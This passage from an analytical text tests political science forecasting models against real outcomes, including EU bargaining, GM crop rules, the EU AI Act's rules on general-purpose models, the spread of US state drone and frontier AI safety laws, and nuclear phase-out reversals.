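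The compromise model performed best. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report in *Evidence with insight* that models of formal procedure performed worst, and that mixed models did worse the more procedure they included. They attribute this to EU officials' habit of seeking everybody's agreement even when the rules let a majority decide, since governments that disagree on one subject may soon need each other's help on another. Alliances shift so much from issue to issue that a single left-to-right scale accounts for only a third of the variation in positions.

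The winning model was still not very accurate. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) reports its average error under each procedure when participants' capabilities are based on their formal voting power. He also used a search algorithm to find the capabilities that best fit the decisions.

| How the EU decided | Issues | Average error, formal voting power | Average error, best-fitting capabilities |
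|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament gives an opinion; governments vote by majority | 55 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Parliament gives an opinion; governments must be unanimous | 39 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Parliament decides jointly; governments vote by majority | 56 | 27.3 | 19.4 |
| Parliament decides jointly; governments must be unanimous | 12 | 19.2 | 6.1 |

Over all 162 issues, the average error with formal voting power is about 23 points out of 100. Some of this error is unavoidable for a model that averages, because where the only options are 0 and 100, a forecast of 46 is off by about half the scale whichever is chosen.

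The unweighted average of the positions, which is 47 in the worked example, was just as accurate. So the claim that outcomes fall near the middle of the positions, rather than where the order of moves would put them, counts as **predicted**. The claim that capability and salience improve the forecast counts as **mispredicted**. Golub notes that, similarly, studies of who got their way in EU bargaining found that governments with more votes did no better than those with fewer.

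The algorithm chose the best-fitting capabilities after seeing the outcomes, so their apparent improvement does not show that they predict better. In the last row, it could adjust 17 capabilities to fit only 12 issues. In the third row, it gave Germany, France, Italy and Britain no power.

Under this formula, a group can move the prediction its way by exaggerating its demands. If B asked for 60 instead of 40, the prediction would rise by about 9 points. Researchers had expected extreme negotiators to lose influence, but Golub found no sign of this, and under majority voting those furthest from the average may even have gained some. His estimates of influence come from the same algorithm, so they give a group only a weak reason to inflate its demands.

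### When the experts gave the positions

The project's researchers asked informants for both the positions and the outcome, so many informants must have known the result when they described what each side had wanted at the start. Someone who knows that a compromise emerged at 50 may remember the governments as less extreme than they were, which would make any model that predicts the middle look more accurate. The modellers could not adjust the positions to favour their own models, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the errors.

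The sample also contains only proposals that the EU adopted. Schneider and colleagues concede that this may have made decision-making look more consensual than it is. It also seriously limits the formula's use to a campaigner in Washington, because the formula can suggest what an AI testing law would contain if it passed, but not whether it will pass.

### Could errors in the data have picked the winner?

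Slapin argued in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that imprecise data favour averaging models. He simulated 150 issues between two players, using the take-it-or-leave-it model to generate the outcomes. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and checked which model seemed to explain the results better.

When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the true model always won. At 4 points it won in 77% of the simulations, and at 8 points in fewer than 2%. Slapin thought one should expect errors of at least about 8 points from interviews of this kind.

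The reason is that the take-it-or-leave-it model often makes its prediction by doubling one player's distance from the status quo, so an error of 5 points in that player's position moves the prediction by 10. In an average, errors in different directions partly cancel out.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, replied that Slapin's result depended on an unrealistic spread of preferences. They simulated positions closer to those in real EU disputes and found that a procedural model, if true, would have won even with large errors in the data. This is a good answer to the charge that procedural models were bound to lose. But some of the evidence on real disputes probably comes from the same sort of interviews, so the simulations don't fully settle how accurate the interviews are.

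A later comparison of models on the EU's budget rules gives some support to both sides. Across 35 disputes between 1997 and 2013, the compromise model again had the smallest average error, at about 18 points. A procedural model came second, at 20, but only under the assumption that a failure to agree would have been very bad for everybody. When the researchers added random errors to the positions, the procedural model fell almost to the bottom of the ranking. The verdict on formal procedure in the 2006 contest is **mispredicted**, but it is less certain than usual.

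### Bueno de Mesquita's models and later data

One of the models compared was Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's, in which participants threaten one another and the weaker side backs down if it expects to lose. CIA analysts used an earlier version in the 1980s, and one of them later reported that it was right about 90% of the time, but outsiders can't check that figure because the agency never published the forecasts in full. On a small set of EU decisions in 1994, his model did as well as the compromise model. On the 162 issues, it did only a little better than the models of formal procedure, and Schneider and colleagues think luck helped it in the smaller trial.

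*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) introduced a replacement for his older model. The new model beat its rivals in most tests on EU data, and it did better the more coercive the politics were. He already knew how the older model had performed on EU decisions, so beating those rivals on new decisions would be stronger evidence.

Many newer decisions are now available for testing. Researchers expanded the original data to 125 proposals, and *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* describes a further expansion to 141 proposals and 363 issues from 1999 to 2019. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui 2026) covers 113 issues from the 2019–2024 Parliament, using interviews with 119 policy experts, documents and amendments. Because amendments are dated, they protect against hindsight better than experts' memories do.

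### Why Europe and America regulated crops differently

The contest covered one political system, but modified crops allow a comparison between the United States and the European Community, because both started from similar policies in the mid-1980s. The United States had already introduced rules for laboratory research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

Officials within the United States and Europe also disagreed among themselves in the same way. In *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (2001), the political scientist David Vogel describes how the Environmental Protection Agency wanted new procedures for the new technique, while the Department of Agriculture and the White House science office wanted to judge each product regardless of how it was made. The European Commission's environment directorate took the more cautious view, and its research directorate objected.

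The cautious side led the drafting in Brussels but not in Washington. The White House set up a working group that met in private. The group concluded in its 1986 Coordinated Framework that existing statutes were sufficient, and it divided the work among three agencies. In Brussels, the environment directorate drafted a new law that covered organisms based on the technique used to produce them, and the research directorate could not change it. The law became Directive 90/220 in 1990. It required companies to get approval before selling a modified crop in Europe and allowed any member government to object.

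Vogel's own explanation gives more weight to politics than to who drafted the rules. American regulators were stricter in the 1970s, and he argues that Europe later went through a similar period of public distrust. In 1996, the first large shipments of modified soybeans arrived and the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. These events can explain why European governments stopped approving modified crops in the late 1990s, but they came too late to explain a directive from 1990.

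Protectionism fits the evidence less well. Vogel points out that Europe grew few soybeans, that the restrictions raised the price of animal feed for European farmers, and that the French government, usually the farmers' strongest supporter, at first supported modified maize. The institutional account fits the 1990 directive well, but nobody seems to have published it as a forecast in 1986, so it is an explanation after the fact.

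### Forecasts of convergence and divergence

Many people expected trade to bring the two sets of rules together. Vogel had argued in the 1990s that exporters to a large, strict market often end up supporting stricter rules at home. American growers' share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, but federal rules hardly moved, partly because subsidies cushioned the farmers. Vogel's argument would have **mispredicted** the outcome for crops, though he had not applied it to them. Prakash and Kollman (2003), in *Biopolitics in the EU and the U.S.*, treated the gap as a puzzle for anyone studying how globalisation affects domestic rules.

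In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, Bernauer (2003) forecast that the gap between European and American rules would last. In Europe, hostile consumers had frightened supermarkets and food companies away from the crops, which split the industry, and a minority of governments could block any relaxation. When stricter countries threatened to keep out products, governments friendlier to the crops accepted tighter rules, because disrupting the common market would have cost them more. In the United States, the industry stayed united and states had little freedom to set their own rules.

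| Bernauer's forecast in 2003 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and the US will stay on course for the next few years | They did | **Predicted**, though "no change" gave the same answer |
| The American complaint at the World Trade Organization will end in formal rulings that don't resolve the dispute | A panel ruled in 2006, and the EU kept its approval system | **Predicted** |
| The organisation will probably uphold the EU's rules | The panel found that the EU had run an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003 and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment | **Mispredicted** |

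The panel did not strike down the EU's approval laws, so even the third forecast was half right.

Bernauer also thought that if American rules tightened, the most likely route was for large states to require labels first. Vermont, one of the smallest states, passed a labelling law in 2014. Food companies lobbied Congress, which replaced Vermont's law with a weaker national requirement in 2016.

European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 any EU country may ban cultivation even of an approved crop, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory. When governments vote on allowing imports of a modified crop for food or animal feed, they usually fail to reach the required majority for or against, and the Commission then approves it. The rules on growing modified crops are strict, while those on importing them for feed are fairly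 open, because the procedures differ in what happens when governments can't agree.

### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the old directive. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on its content. Under that agreement, most of the old rules would not apply to plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, unless the edit makes them tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide.

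This case is hard to explain with the compromise model. The Parliament wanted labels on all products from edited plants, while the Commission and the governments wanted them only on seeds of the lightly regulated kind. If seed-only labels count as 0 and full labelling as 100, the average of the three institutions' positions is 33, but the negotiators settled on 0. The Parliament also asked for a ban on patents and got little more than a duty to disclose them.

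The United States has moved in the same direction less steadily. The Department of Agriculture exempted many edited plants in 2020, but a federal court threw out the exemptions in December 2024. The department is now weighing a replacement for its rules from the late 1980s, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*. So rules on newer techniques have converged somewhat, more than twenty years after the first forecasts. Vogel later argued that American partisanship and Europe's adoption of the precautionary principle had also helped to make EU rules stricter, but neither factor let anyone predict when this change would come.

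### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The argument over whether to regulate the technique or the product recurred with AI, this time over models and their uses. The AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 sorted systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and contained no duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. This initial approach contradicted the view that Europeans always regulate the technique.

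ChatGPT changed the text of the AI Act more than it changed the European Parliament's debate. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (CAIS, 2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT appeared. Yet in June 2023 the Parliament voted to put binding duties on all "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. From Baumgartner and Jones's theory, one would expect a new policy image before a new rule of this size.

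That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, initially without fines. Spain, which was chairing the talks, and other negotiators favoured two tiers. A blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47%, so they needed one more government.

These positions were on record before the final talks, so the compromise formula can be applied to them. A rough scale runs from 0 for no duties on models to 100 for the Parliament's text, with the codes of conduct at 20 and the two-tier plan at 60. Under this procedure the Parliament has nearly half as much formal power as the governments combined, and the Commission has none.

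| Participant | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 100 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| France, Germany and Italy | 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Other governments | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The weighted average is 60, and so is the plain average. On 8 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and follow copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Only the most powerful models, in the first instance those whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, also need safety testing, incident reports and protection against theft. (The EU amended the act in 2026.)

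An exact forecast should make readers suspicious, because the positions are on record but the numbers assigned to them are not, and it is easy to choose numbers that fit once the result is known. If the two-tier plan counts as 40, because most models are exempt from the testing duties, the forecast is 56 and the error is 16. If it counts as 75, because the fines are real and the largest developers are the ones that matter, the forecast is 63 and the error is 12. Both errors are well below the average of 27 for this type of decision, but this is only one issue, and the verdict is **explained afterwards**.

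A simple procedural model does worse. It assumes that refusing a deal would have kept the status quo, at 0, and so predicts that France, Germany and Italy would accept nothing above 40. With one ally they could have blocked the other governments, but they accepted 60, and all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024. They probably accepted because refusing would have endangered the whole act a few months before a European election, which would have been much worse for them than keeping the status quo on this one issue. The model did well on the EU's budget rules under the same assumption.

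The Parliament did less well on policing. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance in the Parliament's 2023 text. The final act lets the police use live facial recognition in public places to find suspects in serious crimes, among other purposes, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Parliament may have conceded this to protect the rules on AI models, since negotiators settled both in the same three days. The 2006 contest included a model of such exchanges, which predicted no better than the compromise model, partly because most of the trades it predicted would have hurt governments outside the deal.

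## Will other governments copy the rule? Drones and state AI laws

The EU negotiated one AI law for 27 countries, but American states write their own laws, so a group that can't get a testing bill through Congress may hope that one state will pass it and others will copy it. Diffusion theory studies whether and why states copy each other's laws. Its researchers have an advantage over people who study policy windows or coalitions, because the dates when states adopt laws are easy to look up.

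### Four reasons to copy

The four mechanisms that Shipan and Volden distinguished in their study of antismoking rules should leave different traces:

| Mechanism | Why a second state acts | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The first state's law worked | Adoptions follow results, and failures don't spread |
| Competition | The state is losing money, firms or residents to a rival | Adoptions cluster among states that share a border or an industry |
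| Imitation | Officials admire the first state or think theirs is like it | States reuse its text before any results are in |
| Coercion | A higher government pays for, requires or forbids the law | Adoptions follow a federal grant, or stop at a federal limit |

Campaigners who expect other governments to learn from the first law should spend money on measuring what it achieves, while those who expect imitation should care more about which state goes first and whose wording it uses.

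### A state's yearly chance of adopting

Berry and Berry's lottery study used an event-history model, which counts each state once a year until it adopts the law and then drops it from the data.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, fitted a model of this kind to 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each state, they took the one-third of other states most similar to it in some respect, such as location, and scored how concentrated adoption was among them. For example, if 16 states have a law, chance would put about five of them among the 15 states nearest to Ohio. Ohio's score for geography is about 0 if five are there, almost 1 if ten are, and almost −1 if none are. For party control, the similar states were those where the same party held the governorship and both chambers.

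Each score changes a state's odds of adopting. The average yearly chance of adoption in recent decades was 5%, which means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. In the 2010s, a score of 1 on party control multiplied the odds by 1.9, raising them to 0.100 and the yearly chance to 9.1%. The table repeats this calculation for the other scores, starting from the same 5% and assuming nothing changes for ten years.

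| Where adoption has concentrated | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance this year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in particular | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 40% |
| States with a similar population and economy | 0.20 | 1.2 | 6.0% | 46% |
| Nearby states | 0.42 | 1.5 | 7.4% | 54% |
| States with a similar presidential vote | 0.48 | 1.6 | 7.8% | 56% |
| States that the same party controls | 0.64 | 1.9 | 9.1% | 61% |
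| All four | 1.74 | 5.7 | 23.1% | 93% |

A state with a score of −1 on all four has a chance of about 1% a year.

These rates are probably too high for a new bill, because DellaVigna and Kim left out laws that fewer than five states adopted. They would have left out Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, which the state has since repealed. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

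### Party has overtaken geography

DellaVigna and Kim estimate that in the 1970s the coefficient for geography was 0.36 and the one for similar presidential votes was 0.10. By the 2010s the coefficient for votes had caught up, and party control, an inconsistent predictor before 2000, had become the strongest. *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (Mallinson 2021), a study of 556 policies, also found that ideology had gained on geography. But Mallinson found that location itself now matters less, while DellaVigna and Kim's coefficient for geography hardly changed.

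Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, shows the change. When states could first join in 1966, their politics did not predict how soon they joined. After 2014, Republican states held out against expanding the programme, even though the federal government paid at least 90% of the cost and more of their residents stood to benefit.

### Inferring who copies whom

Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, used an algorithm to infer which states follow which from the adoption dates of 187 policies, instead of assuming that states follow their neighbours. If Oregon often adopts a policy soon after California does, across many unrelated subjects, the algorithm draws a tie from California to Oregon. It keeps the ties that explain the most adoptions.

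They inferred a separate network for each year from 1960 to 2009, using only adoptions from earlier years, and checked whether a state became more likely to adopt a policy after the states it usually followed had adopted it. The version that predicted best had 300 of 2,450 possible ties and used the previous 35 years of adoptions. Only 10–20% of the ties joined neighbouring states, which make up about 9% of all pairs, so sharing a border explains little about which states follow which.

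No adoption was used to predict itself, so this is an out-of-sample test in one sense. But Desmarais and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings and kept the one that best predicted those same adoptions, which somewhat inflates the fit. They also searched newspapers for the phrase "modeled after" followed by a state's name. States with more followers in the network appeared more often in the articles, with a correlation of 0.70, or about 0.50 after they reduced the influence of New York and California. Adding the network also improved conventional models of adoption, so the claim that states have lasting leaders counts as **predicted**.

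### Acting alike without copying

Suppose states ignore one another. States run by a particular party each have a 10% chance a year of passing some law, and the rest each have a 1% chance. After five years, about 41% of the first group and 5% of the second will have the law. A researcher whose model omitted party would find that states tend to adopt the law after similar states do, and could easily report this as copying.

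DellaVigna and Kim accept that their model can't rule out a common cause, such as a shared lobbyist. Controlling for voters' opinions and migration between states cut the coefficients for geography and demographics by nearly half but hardly changed the one for party control. They also found that, in the last two decades, states that moved from divided government to control by one party became more likely to pass laws that party favoured, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. This is good evidence that party control matters, but not that Democratic states copy one another, because they may be listening to the same donors and campaign groups.

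The wording of laws is better evidence of copying than their dates, since two legislatures are unlikely to write the same sentence independently. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, applied computational methods to 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions and report that the bills often borrow language from one another. But two legislatures that use the same wording may both have copied a lobbyist's template.

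### Drone laws since 2013

In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the national airspace to civilian drones by September 2015. The same statute barred the agency from making new rules for most hobbyists' model aircraft. State legislators worried more about police surveillance. In 2013 they considered drone bills in 43 states and enacted laws in 13, several of which required the police to get a warrant before using a drone. *Current Unmanned Aircraft State Law Landscape*, from ASSURE, a university alliance that does research for the FAA, lists at least 44 states that have enacted drone laws since then.

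At the usual rate of 5% a year, two or three states would have acted in 2013. The 13 states that did had little chance to copy one another, because most state legislatures do their work in the first half of the year. Party doesn't explain the pattern either, since Republican-run Florida, Idaho and Texas and Democratic-run Illinois and Oregon all passed laws. Common causes fit better. Every state faced the same federal deadline and saw the same news about police drones, and the ACLU was campaigning for warrant rules in many of them.

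The count of 44 also exaggerates how far any one rule spread, because a warrant requirement in one state and a ban on hunting with drones in another both count as drone laws.

Cities were slower to adopt drone rules. *Managing disruptive technologies*, a study of the municipal codes of 482 California cities, found that these rules began to spread rapidly only in 2015. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a database of 135 localities with their own rules, and all but three of those localities restricted drones.

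### The limit that federal airspace set

The FAA's 2016 rule for small drones covered non-recreational flights by aircraft under 55 pounds. It generally kept them below 400 feet, in daylight and within the operator's sight, and required operators to pass a test. The agency did not list the state and local laws that the rule displaced. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that required owners to register drones with the city and banned low flights over private property without permission. State laws on police searches, voyeurism and hunting mostly stood, because states control those subjects.

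Federal regulation kept expanding. In 2018 Congress repealed the special protection for hobbyists. FAA rules issued in 2021 allow some flights at night and over people, and require most drones to broadcast their identity and location. In August 2025 the agency proposed general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress gave state and local police authority to counter threatening drones for the first time, and that 23 states had enacted new drone laws in 2026 by June.

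A lawyer could have predicted this division of powers in 2013, because federal control of the airspace is much older than drones. Diffusion theory can accommodate the Newton ruling because it includes coercion by a higher government. But its models record whether a government adopted a rule, so they count Newton's ordinance as an adoption whether or not a judge later strikes it down. The verdict on the federal limit is **explained afterwards**.

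*Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) shows that drone trade associations lobbied states from 2013 to 2019 to nullify local rules. The associations invested more in lobbying where the state government was ideologically distant from the city that had made the rule, where the state had recently sided with other new industries, and where similar firms had already won elsewhere. This last pattern is learning in the theory's sense, but by lobbyists rather than governments.

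### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, the successor to its vetoed SB 1047. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She signed RAISE that month on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version dates from 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315.

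| | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE, final | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties cover developers with | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
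| Largest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for a repeat violation | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| In force | Replaced first | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |

The copying among states is plain in the texts of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They all define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also list the same ten topics for a developer's safety framework, in the same order.

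Small differences in wording show which text each state used. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten topics. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the topics, and Illinois returned to California's wording. But Illinois took its 72-hour deadline and fines from New York. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), proposed a public computing resource called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. Connecticut copied less, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its SB 5 uses California's thresholds and similar whistleblower protections.

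Each state also added provisions of its own. New York created an office with the power to write rules, and large developers pay for it. Illinois is the first American state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's payment can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own law only if that standard requires equally strict audits.

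### Which mechanism was at work

New York can't have learned from the results of SB 53, because the law wasn't yet in force when Hochul substituted its text for that of RAISE. Illinois had little evidence of the law's effects either, since California's first yearly summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027. Competition between states for companies doesn't explain the copying well either. RAISE covers any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever the developer has its offices, so a weaker law would attract few companies to the state.

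Imitation fits much better, and the companies encouraged it. Axios reports that AI companies and startups urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and promotes the shared template as "reverse federalism". Copying weakened New York's law. One person told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that a law meant as a floor would become the ceiling, but Illinois then adopted a stricter law.

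An event-history model would record New York as following California, although New York's legislature had acted first. New York took the content of its law from California but probably would have passed one anyway, unless Hochul would otherwise have vetoed RAISE. Lapowsky points out that a copy in a second state changes little for the largest developers, who must already comply with California's law. It mainly lets another attorney general punish them. An advocacy group that measures progress by the number of states with such a law will therefore overestimate how much new protection each copy provides.

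### What predicts state AI laws

Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. That is about 16%, well above the rate for bills in Congress.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, and that liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which studied bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, found a similar divide, with Republicans favouring minimal regulation. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and traces how it became a party issue. A forecaster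 working in 2019 might therefore have expected AI laws to spread as drone laws had.

### Direction, speed and content

DellaVigna and Kim's paper dates from July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, and its data end in 2020, so frontier AI laws are a fair test of its findings. The paper simulates the spread of a law that begins in California. With coefficients for the 1990s, the law spread mostly through the West, but with those for the 2010s it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast and was less likely to reach Arizona or Utah.

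New York and Illinois, the two states that followed California with a full law, both had Democratic governors and legislatures. In late 2025 Democrats had full control of 14 of the other 49 states, so two states picked at random would both be among them about one time in thirteen. The claim about party therefore counts as **predicted** on direction, though the evidence is thin. The older claim that laws spread to neighbours **mispredicted** both adoptions, since New York and Illinois are far from California and from each other, and Oregon, a Democratic state that borders California, has not acted.

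To use the party claim for prediction, a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a bill is partisan, for example from the votes in the first state's legislature. DellaVigna and Kim found no effect of party control on bipartisan laws, but they classified laws as partisan by looking at which states eventually adopted them. If drone laws are set aside as bipartisan on that basis, no pattern of adoption could contradict the claim.

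An adoption rate of 5% a year across 49 states gives about two adoptions in the nine months between SB 53 and SB 315, which matches the actual number. The same rate was off by a factor of about five for drones in 2013. Diffusion theory doesn't specify which kinds of laws will spread quickly, so the claim that laws spread at some typical pace can't be disproved as stated.

The idea that later adopters reuse earlier text counts as having **predicted** the content of Illinois's law in one respect. A forecaster who had seen New York's substitution could have expected the next state to use California's thresholds, and Illinois did. The theory did not predict the audits, because its standard models record only whether a state has a law.

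The audit clause may spread next. Virginia has already ordered a study of independent verification (DLA Piper, 2026). Applying the 9% yearly chance from the table to the 12 remaining states that Democrats fully controlled in late 2025 gives about one more frontier AI law in 2027, if Congress doesn't override the state laws. Five such laws, or one in a Republican-run state, would be a reason to doubt the model.

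## Will the rule last?

In an event-history model, Colorado would count as an adopter of its 2024 AI law, although it replaced the law before any company had to obey it. Policy feedback theory deals with what happens after adoption.

### How a policy gains defenders or opponents

A policy can pay people who then organise to keep the payments. After the American Civil War, pensions for Union veterans drew more members to a veterans' organisation, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for more generous pensions. A policy can also create an agency whose staff want it to grow, as the officials who ran Social Security did for decades. Companies and families make investments that pay off only if the policy stays, so reversing it costs more each year. Pierson took this last idea, increasing returns, from economics. It implies that older policies are harder to reverse.

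The same processes can also weaken a policy. The EU's support for biofuels at first pleased farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As researchers learned more about how biofuels affected land use and food prices, part of that coalition turned against the policy, and the EU cut it back without ending it.

Galvin and Thurston (2020), in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, argue that policies do not "always, or even very often" create their own defenders, although supporters of a new law often assume they will. The outcome depends on how much support the policy had at the start, which parties were in power, how legislators designed it and how well officials run it. The defenders may not be voters. Galvin and Thurston attribute the survival of the Affordable Care Act largely to hospitals, doctors and insurers. In 2016, the counties where enrolment had risen most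 tended to favour Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal the law. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, also found that policy feedback is not universal and that other influences can offset it.

To forecast a law's future on the day it passes, an analyst would need to know who will gain and lose, how well organised they are, how much people will have invested before a hostile government takes office, whether an agency can run the policy, and how easily the country could manage without it. The theory identifies these factors but not how much each one matters, and it can't predict the next election. If a law survives, a researcher can say that its feedback was self-reinforcing, and if it falls, that its feedback was self-undermining. The general claim that policies shape later politics therefore can't be disproved as stated, but the claim that older policies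 are harder to reverse can be.

### Nuclear phase-outs

Governments meant the phase-outs of nuclear power to be final, which makes them a good test.

| Country | Commitment | Reactors closed | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980: close all 12 by 2010 | 6 | Reversed in 2009–10; the state now plans to own most of a company that will build new reactors |
| Germany | 2011: close all 17 by 2022 | 17 | Carried out by April 2023 |
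| Belgium | 2003: close all 7 by 2025 | 5 | Repealed in May 2025 |
| Switzerland | 2011: phase out all 5; 2017: ban new ones | 1 | The government asked Parliament in 2025 to lift the ban |
| Italy | 1987 and 2011: votes against nuclear power | All, by 1990 | The cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors |

Many people in Sweden stood to lose money if the country kept its 1980 promise to phase out nuclear power, and hardly anyone stood to lose from breaking it. The 1988 plan to close two reactors collapsed within three years, after industry and the trade unions objected to the cost. Bergenäs's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy* cites an estimate that an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor and eliminate 50,000 to 100,000 jobs. A later agreement did close two reactors, in 1999 and 2005. By then the Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear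 power, was calling a phase-out unrealistic because of climate change and electricity prices. It also wanted to join three pro-nuclear parties in an alliance for the 2006 election. The alliance won, and in February 2009 it announced that companies could replace old reactors, though without state money.

Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as in the three decades of the phase-out policy. The owners closed them because electricity was cheap, a tax on reactor capacity had risen and safety upgrades after Fukushima were expensive, as the Pulaski Foundation's *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* explains. In this case the official policy was a poor guide to what happened to the reactors.

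Carl Berglöf, Sweden's national nuclear power coordinator, told Nuclear Engineering International that opinion began to shift in the hot, windless summer of 2018, when reactors supplied up to 75% of the country's electricity. High energy prices and the war in Ukraine followed, and the 2022 election produced the first fully pro-nuclear government in more than 40 years. It plans to add the equivalent of ten large reactors by 2045. In June 2026 it announced that the state would take a 60% stake in the company that intends to build three Rolls-Royce reactors at Ringhals.

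The government also seems to have tried to make this policy hard to reverse. An official inquiry has proposed compensating companies whose reactors close because of political decisions, according to the Swedish government offices' announcement *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas till följd av politiska* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). The Pulaski Foundation warns that such arrangements limit what later governments can do. The September 2026 election might have tested them, because the Centre Party had pledged to support the Social Democrats, who won the most votes. But on 29 November the Centre Party changed sides and joined a coalition that promised to continue the expansion, according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). The new policy has therefore not yet faced a government that opposes it.

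### Why some phase-outs could not be undone

Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out law by a large majority in May 2025, but reactors kept closing, one that September and another in December. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that five of the seven reactors closed between 2022 and 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government arranged for the other two to run until 2035.

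The Belgian state now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, from the French company Engie. They have twice missed their deadline for a deal, mainly because they disagree about the price, and the new deadline is 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). Engie had spent years preparing to leave the business, so it was no longer defending the reactors as their owner might be expected to.

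Germany's phase-out weakened its opponents more. In 2021 the government agreed to compensate the electricity companies with about €2.4 billion. During the energy crisis it extended the last three reactors by only three and a half months. The companies have since been dismantling the plants and have shown little interest in returning to nuclear power. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues trace the nuclear industry's weakness to well before Fukushima in *Comparing electricity transitions*. Demand for electricity grew more slowly in Germany than in Japan, and nuclear power faced competition from coal and a growing renewable energy industry. Renewable energy companies were also an organised group that benefited from the German phase-out, whereas Sweden's had no such group in 1980.

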